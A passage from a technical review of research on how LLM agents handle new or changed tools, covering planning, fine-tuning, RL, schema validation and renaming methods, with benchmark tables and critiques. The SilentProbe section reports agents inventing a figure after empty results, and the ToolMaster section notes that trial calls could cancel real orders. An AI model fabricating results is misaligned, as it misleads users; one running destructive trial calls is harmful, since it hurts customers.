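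FlowAgent also kept its lead in larger tests. With Llama, its success rate stayed close to 76% on new sets of 300, 500 and 800 cases, while SFT's stayed near 62%. With 800 cases, a single score is uncertain by only about 3 points either way.

The result does not depend on one text encoder either. FlowAgent's success rate barely changed when a Llama encoder replaced the default Qwen one, and it fell only to 74% with BERT, an older and simpler encoder. FlowAgent trained in 12 minutes on three GPUs, compared with 49 minutes for ToolRL, and its median response time was only 26 milliseconds longer than the SFT agent's.

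But the paper is inconsistent about whether the SFT baseline received the same compact description of the current state as FlowAgent. According to one passage, it did. In a table of FlowAgent's components, however, a baseline with scores identical to SFT's is marked as lacking the description. Starting from 92 successes in 140 cases, the flow planner added 3 successes, the state description 8 and the stop mechanism 4. If SFT lacked the state description, the largest part of FlowAgent's lead came from extra information in the input, which might have helped SFT too.

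The reported uncertainties also look unusual. FlowAgent's standard deviation is 0.0112 with 140 cases, then 0.0077, 0.0059 and 0.0047 with 300, 500 and 800. This matches a decline in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, as do the figures for SFT and ToolRL. The paper describes these deviations as the spread between five runs with different random seeds. Such a spread should be less regular, and part of it should remain however large the test is, because the trained models differ. These figures warrant caution until another team repeats the experiment.

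Even if all these results hold up, they show only that FlowAgent works well in the main test's two domains. None compares seen tools with unseen ones.

### Whole plans and single steps

FlowAgent plans all the remaining steps but runs only one before it plans again. When Huang and colleagues made it run two tools before replanning, success with Qwen fell from 76% to 74%. Running the entire plan lowered it to 67%, and lowered retail success from 57% to 43%. Results from the shop's database can make later steps wrong, so an agent that ignores those results loses much of the benefit of planning ahead.

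Their theory of error accumulation makes a similar assumption to the bound on unseen tools. If *d*ₕ is the distance between the agent's situation at step *h* and that of a perfect agent, and *a*ₕ is the new error at that step, they assume

*d*ₕ₊₁ ≤ *ρdₕ* + *a*ₕ, with *ρ* < 1.

The condition means that each round of feedback reduces earlier errors. If each of the first four steps of a five-step task adds one unit of new error, the total deviation is 10 without correction and at most about 6.1 when *ρ* is 0.5. The improvement follows from the assumption that feedback helps. An agent that chooses one tool at a time also reads each result before continuing, so it could meet the same condition.

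*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on this question by comparing two ways of prompting the same models. In one, the model chose a single tool call, read the result and then chose the next. In the other, it wrote out the whole plan, ran it, and made a new plan only if a call failed. Most of the about 3,000 questions required queries to a structured database of facts, and the rest required searches of Wikipedia.

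To measure difficulty, they drew each task as a graph of calls. Its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each call depends on the one before, and its breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. One example asks whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. An agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the two companies. These four calls have a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3.

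The two methods were about equally accurate, whatever the depth or breadth of the task. This held when Otani and colleagues made the tools stricter, for example by requiring exact field names. Planning everything first used a third to a half as many tokens. They also point out that many earlier comparisons didn't let whole-plan agents replan, which may have made these agents look more fragile than they are.

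These results support using whole plans to save money, but not to improve accuracy. They also come from tasks that only read information. Suppose the shop's agent plans to call `get_order` and then `cancel_order`. If `get_order` returns "shipped", the call has still succeeded, so an agent that replans only after a failed call would go on to call `cancel_order`. Otani and colleagues accept that checking each result may remain better in exploratory or rapidly changing tasks, which fits the drop in FlowAgent's retail score when it ran whole plans.

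*FlowMAP* (ICML 2026), which also uses flow matching for planning, offers some support for the general idea. It trains a planner together with the part of the agent that acts, and reports better performance than strong baselines when environments change. The planner models how the agent's internal picture of the environment should develop, rather than a path of tools. Those changes involve things such as layouts, moved objects and delayed rewards, so the results don't show how a flow planner would handle a rewritten tool schema.

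### An experiment that would settle the claim

Testing the claim about hints requires the same executor and the same tasks in four conditions: original or rewritten schemas, each with and without a hint. The rewritten tools should do the same jobs under new names and descriptions, while the hints still come from trajectories with the old tools. If *H* is the score with hints and *N* the score without, the benefit lost on the new schemas is

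loss = (*H*ₒₗ𝒹 − *N*ₒₗ𝒹) − (*H*ₙₑ𝓌 − *N*ₙₑ𝓌).

Suppose hints raise the score from 40% to 70% with the old schemas, but only from 40% to 50% with the new ones. Their benefit has shrunk by 20 points, but the shop should keep them because they still help. If hints instead lowered the score with the new schemas from 40% to 30%, the shop should remove them. Also testing the old hints with the new names written in would show how much of the loss came from outdated names.

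Testing the claim about RL requires separate training runs. Researchers could train copies of one model with SFT, GRPO and FlowAgent's method, using the same examples and the same description of the current state. They would then test each copy, and the untrained model, on matched tasks with seen and unseen tools. An RL-trained copy would have overfitted if it scored well on seen tools but its score fell further on unseen tools than the untrained model's did. Each method would need several runs so that a single failed run could not decide the outcome, and the comparison would need at least one RL method as strong as Agent-R1.

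The test would have to be much larger than 140 cases. If scores are around 60% and each condition has its own cases, measuring a loss to within 5 points either way takes about 1,500 decisions per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition would normally reduce that number. The 599 held-out tools could supply 1,500 decisions at two or three per tool, which would also keep a few difficult tools from dominating the result. Researchers should also score decisions to stop separately from the choice of an unseen tool.

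## Widening training so that it carries over to new tools

An agent trained only on successful calls to a fixed set of tools gets no practice with renamed tools, unexpected errors or impossible requests. Developers can add such cases to the training data, teach the agent to experiment with a new tool, or have it plan in terms of functions that old and new tools share. All of these methods have raised test scores, but this may only be because the training included the same kind of change as the test. Developers also need to know how the agent handles kinds of change that were not in its training.

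### Adding altered examples to supervised fine-tuning

Lv and colleagues proposed Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT) to address the weaknesses they had found in SFT. PAFT keeps the same model and loss and changes only the data, so that 30% of the examples are successful trajectories with one of three kinds of alteration.

- **Faulty feedback.** A call returns a message that the tool or a value is out of date, and the example continues with a corrected call.
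- **Unsolvable tasks.** A necessary tool fails, there is no alternative, and the example ends with a refusal.
- **Altered names.** Another model rewrites tool names and documentation using synonyms and meaningless additions.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures show the share of normal accuracy the model lost in each test, and the last column shows how often it correctly declined to answer.

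| Altered examples | Familiar tool forbidden | Call redirected to another tool | Dependencies reversed (as labelled) | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| Faulty feedback only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Altered names only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |

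The column for reversed dependencies is probably mislabelled, because its figures for ordinary SFT match the paper's detailed results for the medical tools at all four saved training steps. In the detailed results for reversed dependencies, the ordinary SFT model lost 51.8% of its accuracy after 800 steps, but the column gives 28.0%. PAFT therefore seems to help with a new domain, but its effect on reversed dependencies is unknown.

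The meaning of "normal accuracy" for the PAFT model is also unclear. After 200 steps, the model scored 28.6% above this baseline in the forbidden-tool test. A model is unlikely to do that much better on a harder test than on the unaltered one, so the baseline is probably the score of ordinary SFT with unaltered tools. If so, the PAFT model answered about 79% of questions correctly in the forbidden-tool test after 800 steps, compared with 41% for ordinary SFT. It would have scored about 85% after 400 steps, which suggests that longer training did some harm.

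The results don't include a PAFT score with unaltered tools, so they don't show whether the altered examples made the model worse at ordinary requests. They also don't show how often the model refuses when it should continue. It handled redirected calls well, so it can't be refusing after every error, but the shop should also test it with a plain error when another tool could do the job.

### Coverage or generalisation

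Most of PAFT's improvement seems to come from the model doing better on the kinds of problem it has practised. Learning to correct a call after an error message raised refusals only from 0.2% to 1.7%, even though both tasks require reading an error message. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test. This prevents the model from memorising test cases, but redirected calls and fatal errors are still among the kinds of problem it saw in training.

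The results for altered names are better evidence of generalisation. The model practised on synonyms and meaningless additions, but the test kept a familiar name and changed the description to forbid the tool's use. The loss still fell from 50.4% to 14.9%, probably because varied names taught the model to pay more attention to descriptions, as they did in the Sokoban experiments. Using all three kinds of alteration reduced the loss to 4.1%, so the other examples must have helped too.

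PAFT takes little setup because it needs no environment in which an agent can practise, but someone has to write or generate and check a correct continuation for every altered example. The proportion of altered examples mattered somewhat. With 20% altered, the model refused after 90.4% of fatal errors and lost more accuracy in the other tests, while 40% was slightly worse than 30% in all four tests.

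### Teaching a model to notice a better tool

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) prepares models for changes in the list of available tools by training them on pairs of examples that have the same request but different lists.

In one kind of pair, the first list has no suitable tool, so the model should answer without one, and the second list adds a suitable tool, which the model should call. In the other kind, the first list has a tool that only partly meets the request, and the second adds a better one. For instance, a customer might ask what is in order 1042 and whether it has shipped. If the shop offers only `get_order_status`, the model should use it to give a partial answer. If the shop also offers `get_order`, the model should call that instead.

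One study started from 800 requests that each needed one tool and used GPT-4o to write weaker versions of the tools, along with new requests. This produced 834 synthetic tools and 33,286 training examples. The study also trained models to rank the available tools before calling the best one. Without the ranking step, the share of correct tool choices fell from 90.2% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 80.3% to 69.4% for Mistral-7B.

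Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool 40.5% of the time. After training, it did better than GPT-4o, which scored 75.9% without further training. Llama's accuracy on argument values improved less, from 50.3% to 77.6%.

GenTool reports much smaller gains with new requests. Its average gain over the best baseline was 18.4% when the tool was new to the model but the request was familiar, and 2.8% when both were new. The familiar requests had appeared in training with no suitable tool or only a weak one, so a model could have memorised an answer that was now wrong. GenTool mostly corrects this problem, which is useful, but a shop will rarely receive a request that matches a training example word for word.

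### How many synthetic tools, and how varied

Developers can easily generate many new tool schemas with a language model, but the GenTool experiments suggest that the variety of tools matters more than their number.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained models only on a narrow set of examples, selected for their relevance to the test tools and requests. Llama-3.1-8B then chose the right tool 17.1% of the time, less than half its score before this training, and Mistral-7B fell from 45.3% to 11.6%.

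They also counted how many training examples involved tools similar to each test tool. For unseen tools, accuracy rose from about 82% to 98% as related examples increased, then dropped to about 84% beyond roughly 2,000 examples. They suspect that too many similar examples led the model to overfit. But a tool with thousands of related examples also tends to have many look-alikes, which would make the correct tool harder to choose. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the number of related examples for the same test tools.

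Training on a mix of situations also helped. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.0% when it trained only on pairs that added a tool where none had been suitable, 63.4% when it trained only on pairs that added a stronger one, and 90.2% when it trained on both. Part of this gain may come from the extra data, but Laskar and colleagues' results with mixed datasets also suggest that variety helps.

These findings come from models with at most eight billion parameters and from tasks that need only one tool. GPT-4o generated some of the test tools, so the tests don't measure how well the models would handle schemas written by many companies.

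### Randomised examples for reinforcement learning

In robotics, engineers often use domain randomisation, training a robot in simulations with randomly varied friction, lighting and textures so that real-world conditions are less likely to fall outside those it trained on. Zhou and colleagues applied this technique to tool use in their method ToolRL-DR.

They took Qian and colleagues' ToolRL recipe for training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and kept its code, reward and settings. They changed only the roughly 4,000 training examples, using 16 kinds of alteration. Four of these changed the wording of requests or descriptions, six added look-alike tools, and six gave misleading information about, for example, a tool's cost or speed. They altered every example in one version and about half in another.

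Zhou and colleagues left failed calls out of the training data to test whether the benefits carried over. The table shows accuracy on AgentRobustBench, calculated from their published scores and drops.

| Training | Unaltered | Changed wording | Look-alikes | Misleading information | First call fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT, unaltered examples | 59.8% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
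| RL, unaltered examples | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| RL, half altered | 65.8% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 29.4% | 42.6% |
| RL, all altered | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Altering all the training examples raised accuracy by about 12 points when misleading information was present and had no clear effect on unaltered tasks. It didn't help with look-alikes, even though six of the 16 alterations gave the model practice with them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's size limits its performance here.

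When given a misleading description, the model was wrong more than two thirds of the time. When the correct tool's name was also abbreviated, accuracy was 11.8%.

### How much carried over to changes left out of training

After a failed first call, the untrained model recovered 37.1% of the time. Ordinary RL lowered this rate to 32.3%, while training on altered examples raised it to 41.2%. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement over ordinary RL as closing about 27% of the gap between ordinary RL's accuracy on unaltered tasks and its accuracy after a failed call. But about half of that improvement only made up for the decline under ordinary RL.

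The trained model improved mainly by giving up less often. In 1,194 tests, it failed to make another call about 240 times, compared with 380 for ordinary RL. It made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, but still had 106 more successes. More persistence helps after a brief outage, but it can be dangerous if the agent repeats a payment that has already gone through.

In one of the failed-call tests, the schema changes and the tool returns a message that one of its parameters is no longer valid. Accuracy was 2.5% with SFT, 38.2% with ordinary RL, 45.2% with all examples altered and 49.7% with half altered. However, the scoring compares the new call with the original reference answer, so it may penalise an agent that sensibly removes the invalid parameter.

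Zhou and colleagues got a cleaner estimate of how much carries over by training a model with changed wording and look-alikes but no misleading information, then testing it on misleading information. It scored 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary RL. Adding misleading information to a training set of the same size raised the score to 30.3%. Just over a third of the total gain therefore came from training on the other changes, while the rest required examples of misleading information.

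Each of the two main training runs took a little over nine hours on two workstation GPUs, and the method needs no live tools. Across all the altered tests, however, the trained three-billion-parameter model scored 46.3%, while Qwen3-14B scored 52.9% without this training. A developer who can afford to run the larger model might therefore gain more by switching to it than by training the smaller one.

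The tests cover only single requests, not longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues kept the test tasks separate from the training examples, but they didn't break down the results by whether the model had already seen the tools. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new kinds of change than about unseen tools.

### Learning by trying

A written schema can leave out details that a single call would reveal, such as the format of a date or what happens when a search finds nothing. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method, ToolMaster, to train models to experiment with tools before relying on them.

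1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, tries out the available tools with sample inputs, then solves the task and corrects its mistakes along the way. The researchers keep only the successful trajectories that follow this pattern.
2. The smaller model learns to imitate these trajectories through SFT on a set of 1,500 ToolBench requests.
3. The model then practises on another 800 requests with GRPO. It receives one point for following the required format and one for a correct final answer, as judged by another language model.

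The reward doesn't count the experiments themselves. The model benefits from making them only if they help it reach the right answer.

When the shop adds `list_orders`, an agent trained this way might first call it with a sample customer number. If the result contains only the last 30 days of orders, the agent could then set a start date before answering a question about last year.

Gao and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks outside ToolBench. TMDB involves a film database, and ToolHop requires several dependent calls. FTRL in the table is another RL method.

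| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, TMDB | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolHop | Qwen3-8B, TMDB | Qwen3-8B, ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 16.7% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
| SFT on successful trajectories | 65.0% | 27.4% | 70.0% | 43.7% |
| FTRL | 56.0% | 29.1% | 81.0% | 40.3% |
| ToolMaster | 86.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 45.0% |

ToolMaster scored highest in every column, but its advantage was much smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B. On TMDB, the gain over no training shrank from 17 points to 3. A stronger model may already handle unfamiliar tools well, so these results don't show that the best current models would benefit.

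Trying out the tools also accounts for only part of ToolMaster's gains. On StableToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% without training and 66.4% with ToolMaster. It scored 61.5% when it learned from successful trajectories without trial steps and then went through the same kind of RL. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, and including the trial steps added about 5 points. However, StableToolBench is closely related to the training data, and the trial steps might matter more elsewhere.

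Gao and colleagues sorted the ToolHop tools by familiarity, measured by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. The version without trials tended to call the most familiar tools too often, even when the task needed all kinds equally. ToolMaster spread its calls more evenly, and its advantage was larger on questions that required at least one unfamiliar tool. It also made fewer calls that failed because of a wrong tool or argument.

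PEARL also did much worse on ToolHop without its exploration phase, which further suggests that trying tools helps. PEARL explores each tool in advance, while ToolMaster experiments during each task. Exploring in advance and storing the results would be cheaper for a shop with many similar requests, but the stored results could become outdated when a tool changes.

Experimenting slows each answer, because the agent has to wait for extra calls. It can also cause harm. A trial call to `get_order` only reads a record, but one to `cancel_order` could cancel a customer's lamp order. Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated test environment for tools with such effects. The shop could also allow experiments only with tools that read data, though the agent would then learn nothing about the tools where mistakes do the most harm.

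### Planning by function

An agent can also reuse what it knows about old tools if it recognises that a new tool does the same job. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a planner that first decides which functions a task needs, such as looking up a record and then cancelling it, and then selects the tools.

To prepare the planner, a language model splits each schema into a description of the tool's function and a description of its subject. For `get_order`, the function is to look up a record and the subject is shop orders. A program then sorts the tools into 30 groups using only the function descriptions, so `get_order` and a clinic's `get_appointment` could end up in the same group.

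The program next replaces each tool in the past trajectories with its group and counts which groups follow each other. The weight of a transition from group *c* to group *c*′ is

*w*(*c*, *c*′) = *n*(*c* → *c*′) / *n*(*c* → any group),

where *n* is the number of times the transition occurred. If a cancellation followed 30 of 100 look-ups, the weight from looking up to cancelling is 0.3. When the shop adds `void_purchase`, the program places it in the group with the closest function. The new tool inherits that group's transitions, even though no past trajectory contains it.

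For each request, the planner receives the relevant part of this graph as text and writes a complete sequence of functions. A second model chooses a tool for each function, fills in the arguments, and specifies whether each value comes from the request or from an earlier tool's output. For example, the order number for `cancel_order` might come from the customer or from the result of `list_orders`. Both models learn through GRPO, and an argument with the wrong source earns no credit.

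You et al. trained on tasks involving AI models and media files, then tested on three benchmarks with entirely different tools. DailyLifeAPIs covers everyday tasks, Seal-Tools includes calls that depend on each other, and ToolAlpaca has simulated services in many categories. The table shows the share of plans with correct calls and arguments. ToolRL was the strongest baseline in all six comparisons.

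| Model | Benchmark | ToolRL | ToolLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DailyLifeAPIs | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seal-Tools | 47.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToolAlpaca | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DailyLifeAPIs | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Seal-Tools | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToolAlpaca | 35.8% | 40.7% |

ToolLIFT's average lead was 4.2 points on these benchmarks, compared with 1 point on the two it had trained for. This is consistent with planning by function helping with unseen tools, although the familiar benchmarks may also have left less room for improvement.

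Better tool choice doesn't explain all of the gains. With Qwen on Seal-Tools, the F1 score for selecting tools fell slightly, from 98.7 to 98.4, while the share of fully correct plans rose by 9 points. That improvement must have come from better arguments or better links between calls. On ToolAlpaca, however, tool selection improved from 74.2 to 82.0 with Qwen and from 68.3 to 82.6 with Llama.

You and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama.

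| Version | Familiar tools (HuggingFace) | Unseen tools (DailyLifeAPIs) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 77.4% | 69.3% |
| Without the function graph | 76.1% | 60.9% |
| Without the planner | 75.6% | 55.3% |
| Without separate scoring of argument sources | 76.0% | 58.0% |
| Without errors in the training plans | 75.4% | 53.6% |

Removing the function graph lowered the score by 8.4 points on unseen tools, compared with 1.4 on seen tools. But the largest drop came from removing a feature that resembles PAFT. During training, the system sometimes deletes, adds or replaces a function in the correct plan before passing it to the second model, which still has to produce the right calls. Without this training, the second model handles the planner's mistakes poorly. The incomplete versions all scored below ToolRL on unseen tools, so a developer can't expect much from adopting the graph alone.

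The scores measure agreement with a reference plan, not execution results. ToolLIFT also writes its whole plan before it receives any tool output, an approach that lowered FlowAgent's success rate.

Grouping tools by function can also hide important differences. A tool that cancels one order and a tool that cancels all of a customer's orders would probably share a group, so the second model would have to distinguish them by their schemas.

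## Detecting and repairing failed calls when a tool changes

Providers change their tools too often for a team to retrain its agent every time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The team can instead leave the model unchanged and have its application check each call, send faulty ones back for correction, or rename the tools to suit the model. These methods can repair many calls that don't fit the schema, but they help much less with calls that fit the schema and do the wrong thing.

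### Validating a call and repairing it once

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) studies changes to a tool's names, description or neighbouring tools that don't affect what the tool does. Its repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no training.

Suppose a provider renames the `order_id` argument of `get_order` to `ref`, but forgets to update an example in the description. The model follows the old example:

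```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "W-1042"}}
```

SchemaShield-Lite handles the call in four steps.

1. A program compares the call with the current schema, checking the tool name, the required arguments and the structure.
2. If it finds a fault, it writes an error report. Here the report states that the required argument `ref` is missing.
3. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the tools on the current list. This call names `get_order`, so the program skips this step.
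4. The model receives the conversation, a short summary of the tool with its current argument names, the faulty call and the error report. It then gets one chance to write a corrected call, restricted to the same tool if the model's provider supports this.

The corrected call is:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"ref": "W-1042"}}
```

A call that passes the first check runs unchanged. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a similar check for longer tasks, with a fixed number of repairs allowed per trajectory. Once the agent has used them all, the system logs further errors without retrying.

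### How much the repairs recovered

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, in which several people mention the details needed for a call, and on 200 requests from the function-calling test BFCL. They renamed and reordered arguments and added outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions. They also added one look-alike tool on DICE-BENCH and three on BFCL.

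With these changes, repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. The table shows separate runs comparing repair with simpler kinds of retry.

| Response to the changed tools | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Prompt with a warning and the list of tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
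| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Repeating the same prompt is a weak baseline because, with random sampling turned off, the model would mostly repeat its first answer. The warning with a list of tools is a fairer comparison, and SchemaShield-Lite still beat it by 6 and 17 points. Without the step that chooses again when a call names no tool, accuracy after repair fell to 78.0% on DICE-BENCH and 72.5% on BFCL.

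Some of the gain came from fixing errors that the tool changes hadn't caused. The model had also failed with the original tools in 10 of the 29 extra successes on DICE-BENCH and 12 of the 45 on BFCL. Among cases that the model got right before the changes and wrong after them, repair recovered 19 of 22 on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on BFCL. It broke no correct answers, partly because it is designed to leave valid calls alone.

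Repair used 33% more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47% more on BFCL. In another BFCL run, 27% of calls needed a repair and each repair took 13 seconds on average, which added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request.

Showing the model the short tool summary before its first attempt may be cheaper. On BFCL, this raised accuracy with changed tools from 64.0% to 81.0% without any repair. However, in that set of experiments the system knew the correct tool in advance. If the summary covered only that tool, it revealed part of the answer. The shop should test this approach with summaries of all its tools.

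The strongest results come from Qwen models. On BFCL, repair raised the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 63.5% to 84.5%, but raised Llama-4-Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often left out the tool name, even when asked to choose again, and repair recovered just 1 of the 11 cases that the changes had broken. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and repair brought it back to 86.0%.

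The changes were also synthetic. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 real changes announced by Notion and Stripe. Six matched closely, three were similar, and two were larger restructurings that the method was not designed for. They also warn that automatic repair could hide a malicious tool added to the list, so the shop should check where new tools come from.

### Which changes do the damage

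To find out which changes mattered most, Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied them separately to the 300 DICE-BENCH cases.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Argument names and order | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One look-alike tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

Adding a look-alike tool caused most of the drop in score. The losses from new descriptions and argument names are too small to separate from chance, because the score with unaltered tools varied by three cases between runs. But every DICE-BENCH case originally offered only one tool, so the look-alike also forced the model to choose between tools for the first time. The effect could be different in a system that already has a dozen tools.

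In the main run by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 20 of the 22 newly failed calls were invalid or incomplete, and the other two had wrong values. None was a valid call to the look-alike tool. These counts suggest a slightly different cause from the one they give, which is confusion between the two tools. The longer tool list seems to have made the model write incomplete calls, often without a tool name, and a validator can catch those.

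Wider tests also suggest that new wording alone does little harm. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on tools rewritten in up to 32 equivalent ways. Adding prefixes to names, removing descriptions and reordering arguments had little effect on most models, which is consistent with the small losses from renaming in ToolRobustBench.

Merging tools did more harm. For example, the shop might replace `get_order` and `cancel_order` with a single `manage_order` tool that has an `action` argument. Merging all the functions in a subject area this way lowered success by a median of 19 points. Qwen3 and the smaller Qwen2.5 models often kept calling the old functions as separate tools, while Qwen3.5 hardly ever did.

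Adding one sentence that explained how to call the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 64%. Forcing the model's first call to fit the schema worked equally well. Neither fix helped with most other changes, and the second fix lowered success from 28% to 17% when the tools required the agent to open a transaction, enter each argument separately and then commit.

Results on longer tasks are less reassuring. For MCPEvol-Bench, Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers over five rounds, then gave agents tasks that needed about four calls each. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Newer models have since replaced all three. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions were among the most harmful changes, each lowering scores by nearly a point, while removing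 tools barely lowered them.

Rewritten descriptions probably did more harm here because some of them included new advice. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, and it originally found them all by searching by city. The update added a note to the description that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent searched between one station in each city and missed the other trains. These calls were valid, but searching by city was still valid too.

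Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third after the updates, while violations of the call format hardly increased. A validator that checks only the call format would therefore have missed most of the added errors. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score from 6.24 to 6.71, and modules for reflection and planning helped slightly less. The published comparison covers only the updated servers, so these modules may improve the agent in general rather than help it handle updates in particular.

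### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

If a customer only wants to know whether order 1042 has shipped, a call to `cancel_order` with W-1042 is valid but wrong. It produces no error report, so SchemaShield-Lite never tries to repair it.

On DICE-BENCH, 2 of the 22 failures caused by the changes were valid but wrong, and on BFCL none of the 45 were. The share was higher among all wrong calls to the changed tools, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, at 22 of 85 (26%) on DICE-BENCH and 11 of 84 (13%) on BFCL. These figures are better for the shop to plan with, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it.

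A validator can also enforce only the rules in the schema. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 721,320 parameters in public API documents and found that 84.8% had no rule that a program could check, such as a list of allowed values or a required format. They then sent altered values to live services from 27 vendors. All 111 faulty calls produced an error when the schema contained the rule, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the description contained it.

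In one example, a search for people with the seniority `vp` returned 28,417 results, but the same search with `vice_president` returned none and gave no error. In another, the service ignored a badly formatted company size and returned the same number of results as a search without that filter.

Agents rarely recovered from such failures. In 94 tests that ended with an empty result, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the tests they told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% they invented a figure. For one parameter whose description gave only one example, adding the allowed values to the schema reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Li and colleagues disclose their affiliation with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors.

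The shop could add a rule of this kind to the order number:

```json
"ref": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^W-[0-9]+$"}
```

The validator would then reject "1042" but still accept "W-1024". To catch that mistake, something has to compare the call with the customer's request.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check calls for syntactic errors and a second language model to check for semantic ones, such as a company name where the tool needed a stock ticker. In a test, the rules caught every syntactic error and the second model caught 63% to 71% of semantic errors. Gecko also simulates each tool's response, and a model judges whether the outcome meets the request before any real tool runs. With this feedback, GPT-4o improved from 76.9% to 84.6% on a version of BFCL.

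The judge still missed one in eight failed attempts. A simulation based on the schema also can't reveal a change that the provider never documented. For a risky action, the shop can add a fixed rule, such as refusing `cancel_order` unless `get_order` has just returned "processing" for the same order.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

PA-Tool, the renaming method from *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, is meant to prevent faulty calls by replacing unfamiliar names with ones the model is likely to write anyway. Training on altered names instead teaches the model to handle unfamiliar ones.

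1. The model reads a tool's description without its name and suggests a name 32 times, with some randomness.
2. A program counts how many of the other suggestions resemble each one.
3. It chooses the suggestion with the highest count. If there is a tie, it takes the one closest to the name the model writes without randomness.
4. It repeats this for the arguments and stores a table of old and new names. The model sees the new names, and the application translates its calls back.

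The count for a suggestion *s*ᵢ is

*φ*(*s*ᵢ) = number of other suggestions *s*ⱼ with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2 ℓ,

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest has 20 characters, names up to four edits apart support each other. `get_order_status` and `get_order_state` are two edits apart, so each adds one to the other's count, while `order_lookup` adds to neither. The researchers treat a large cluster of similar names as a sign that the model met that name often in pretraining.

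RoTBench tests how much tool names matter by corrupting them while leaving the descriptions intact. The table shows how often each model chose the right tool.

| Tool names | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Slightly misspelled | 37.1% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Reversed or random | 31.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Swapped between tools | 48.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
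| Chosen by PA-Tool | 68.6% | 62.9% | 55.2% |

Even slight misspellings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21 points. Swapped names did less harm, although they would badly mislead a model that relied on names alone, so the models must also have used the descriptions. They may have had trouble partly because they had to copy odd names exactly. That would also help explain why random names hurt so few of the models that Liu and colleagues tested with rewritten tools, because those agents received an error after a wrong name and could try again.

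With PA-Tool, Llama-3.1-8B made 11 more correct choices in 105 cases. On another benchmark, MetaTool, PA-Tool cut the same model's calls to non-existent tools by 80%. Success on whole tasks improved less. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, it rose from 6.8% to 9.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.7% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, so both models still failed about nine times in ten. Renaming hundreds of tools took at most 16 seconds.

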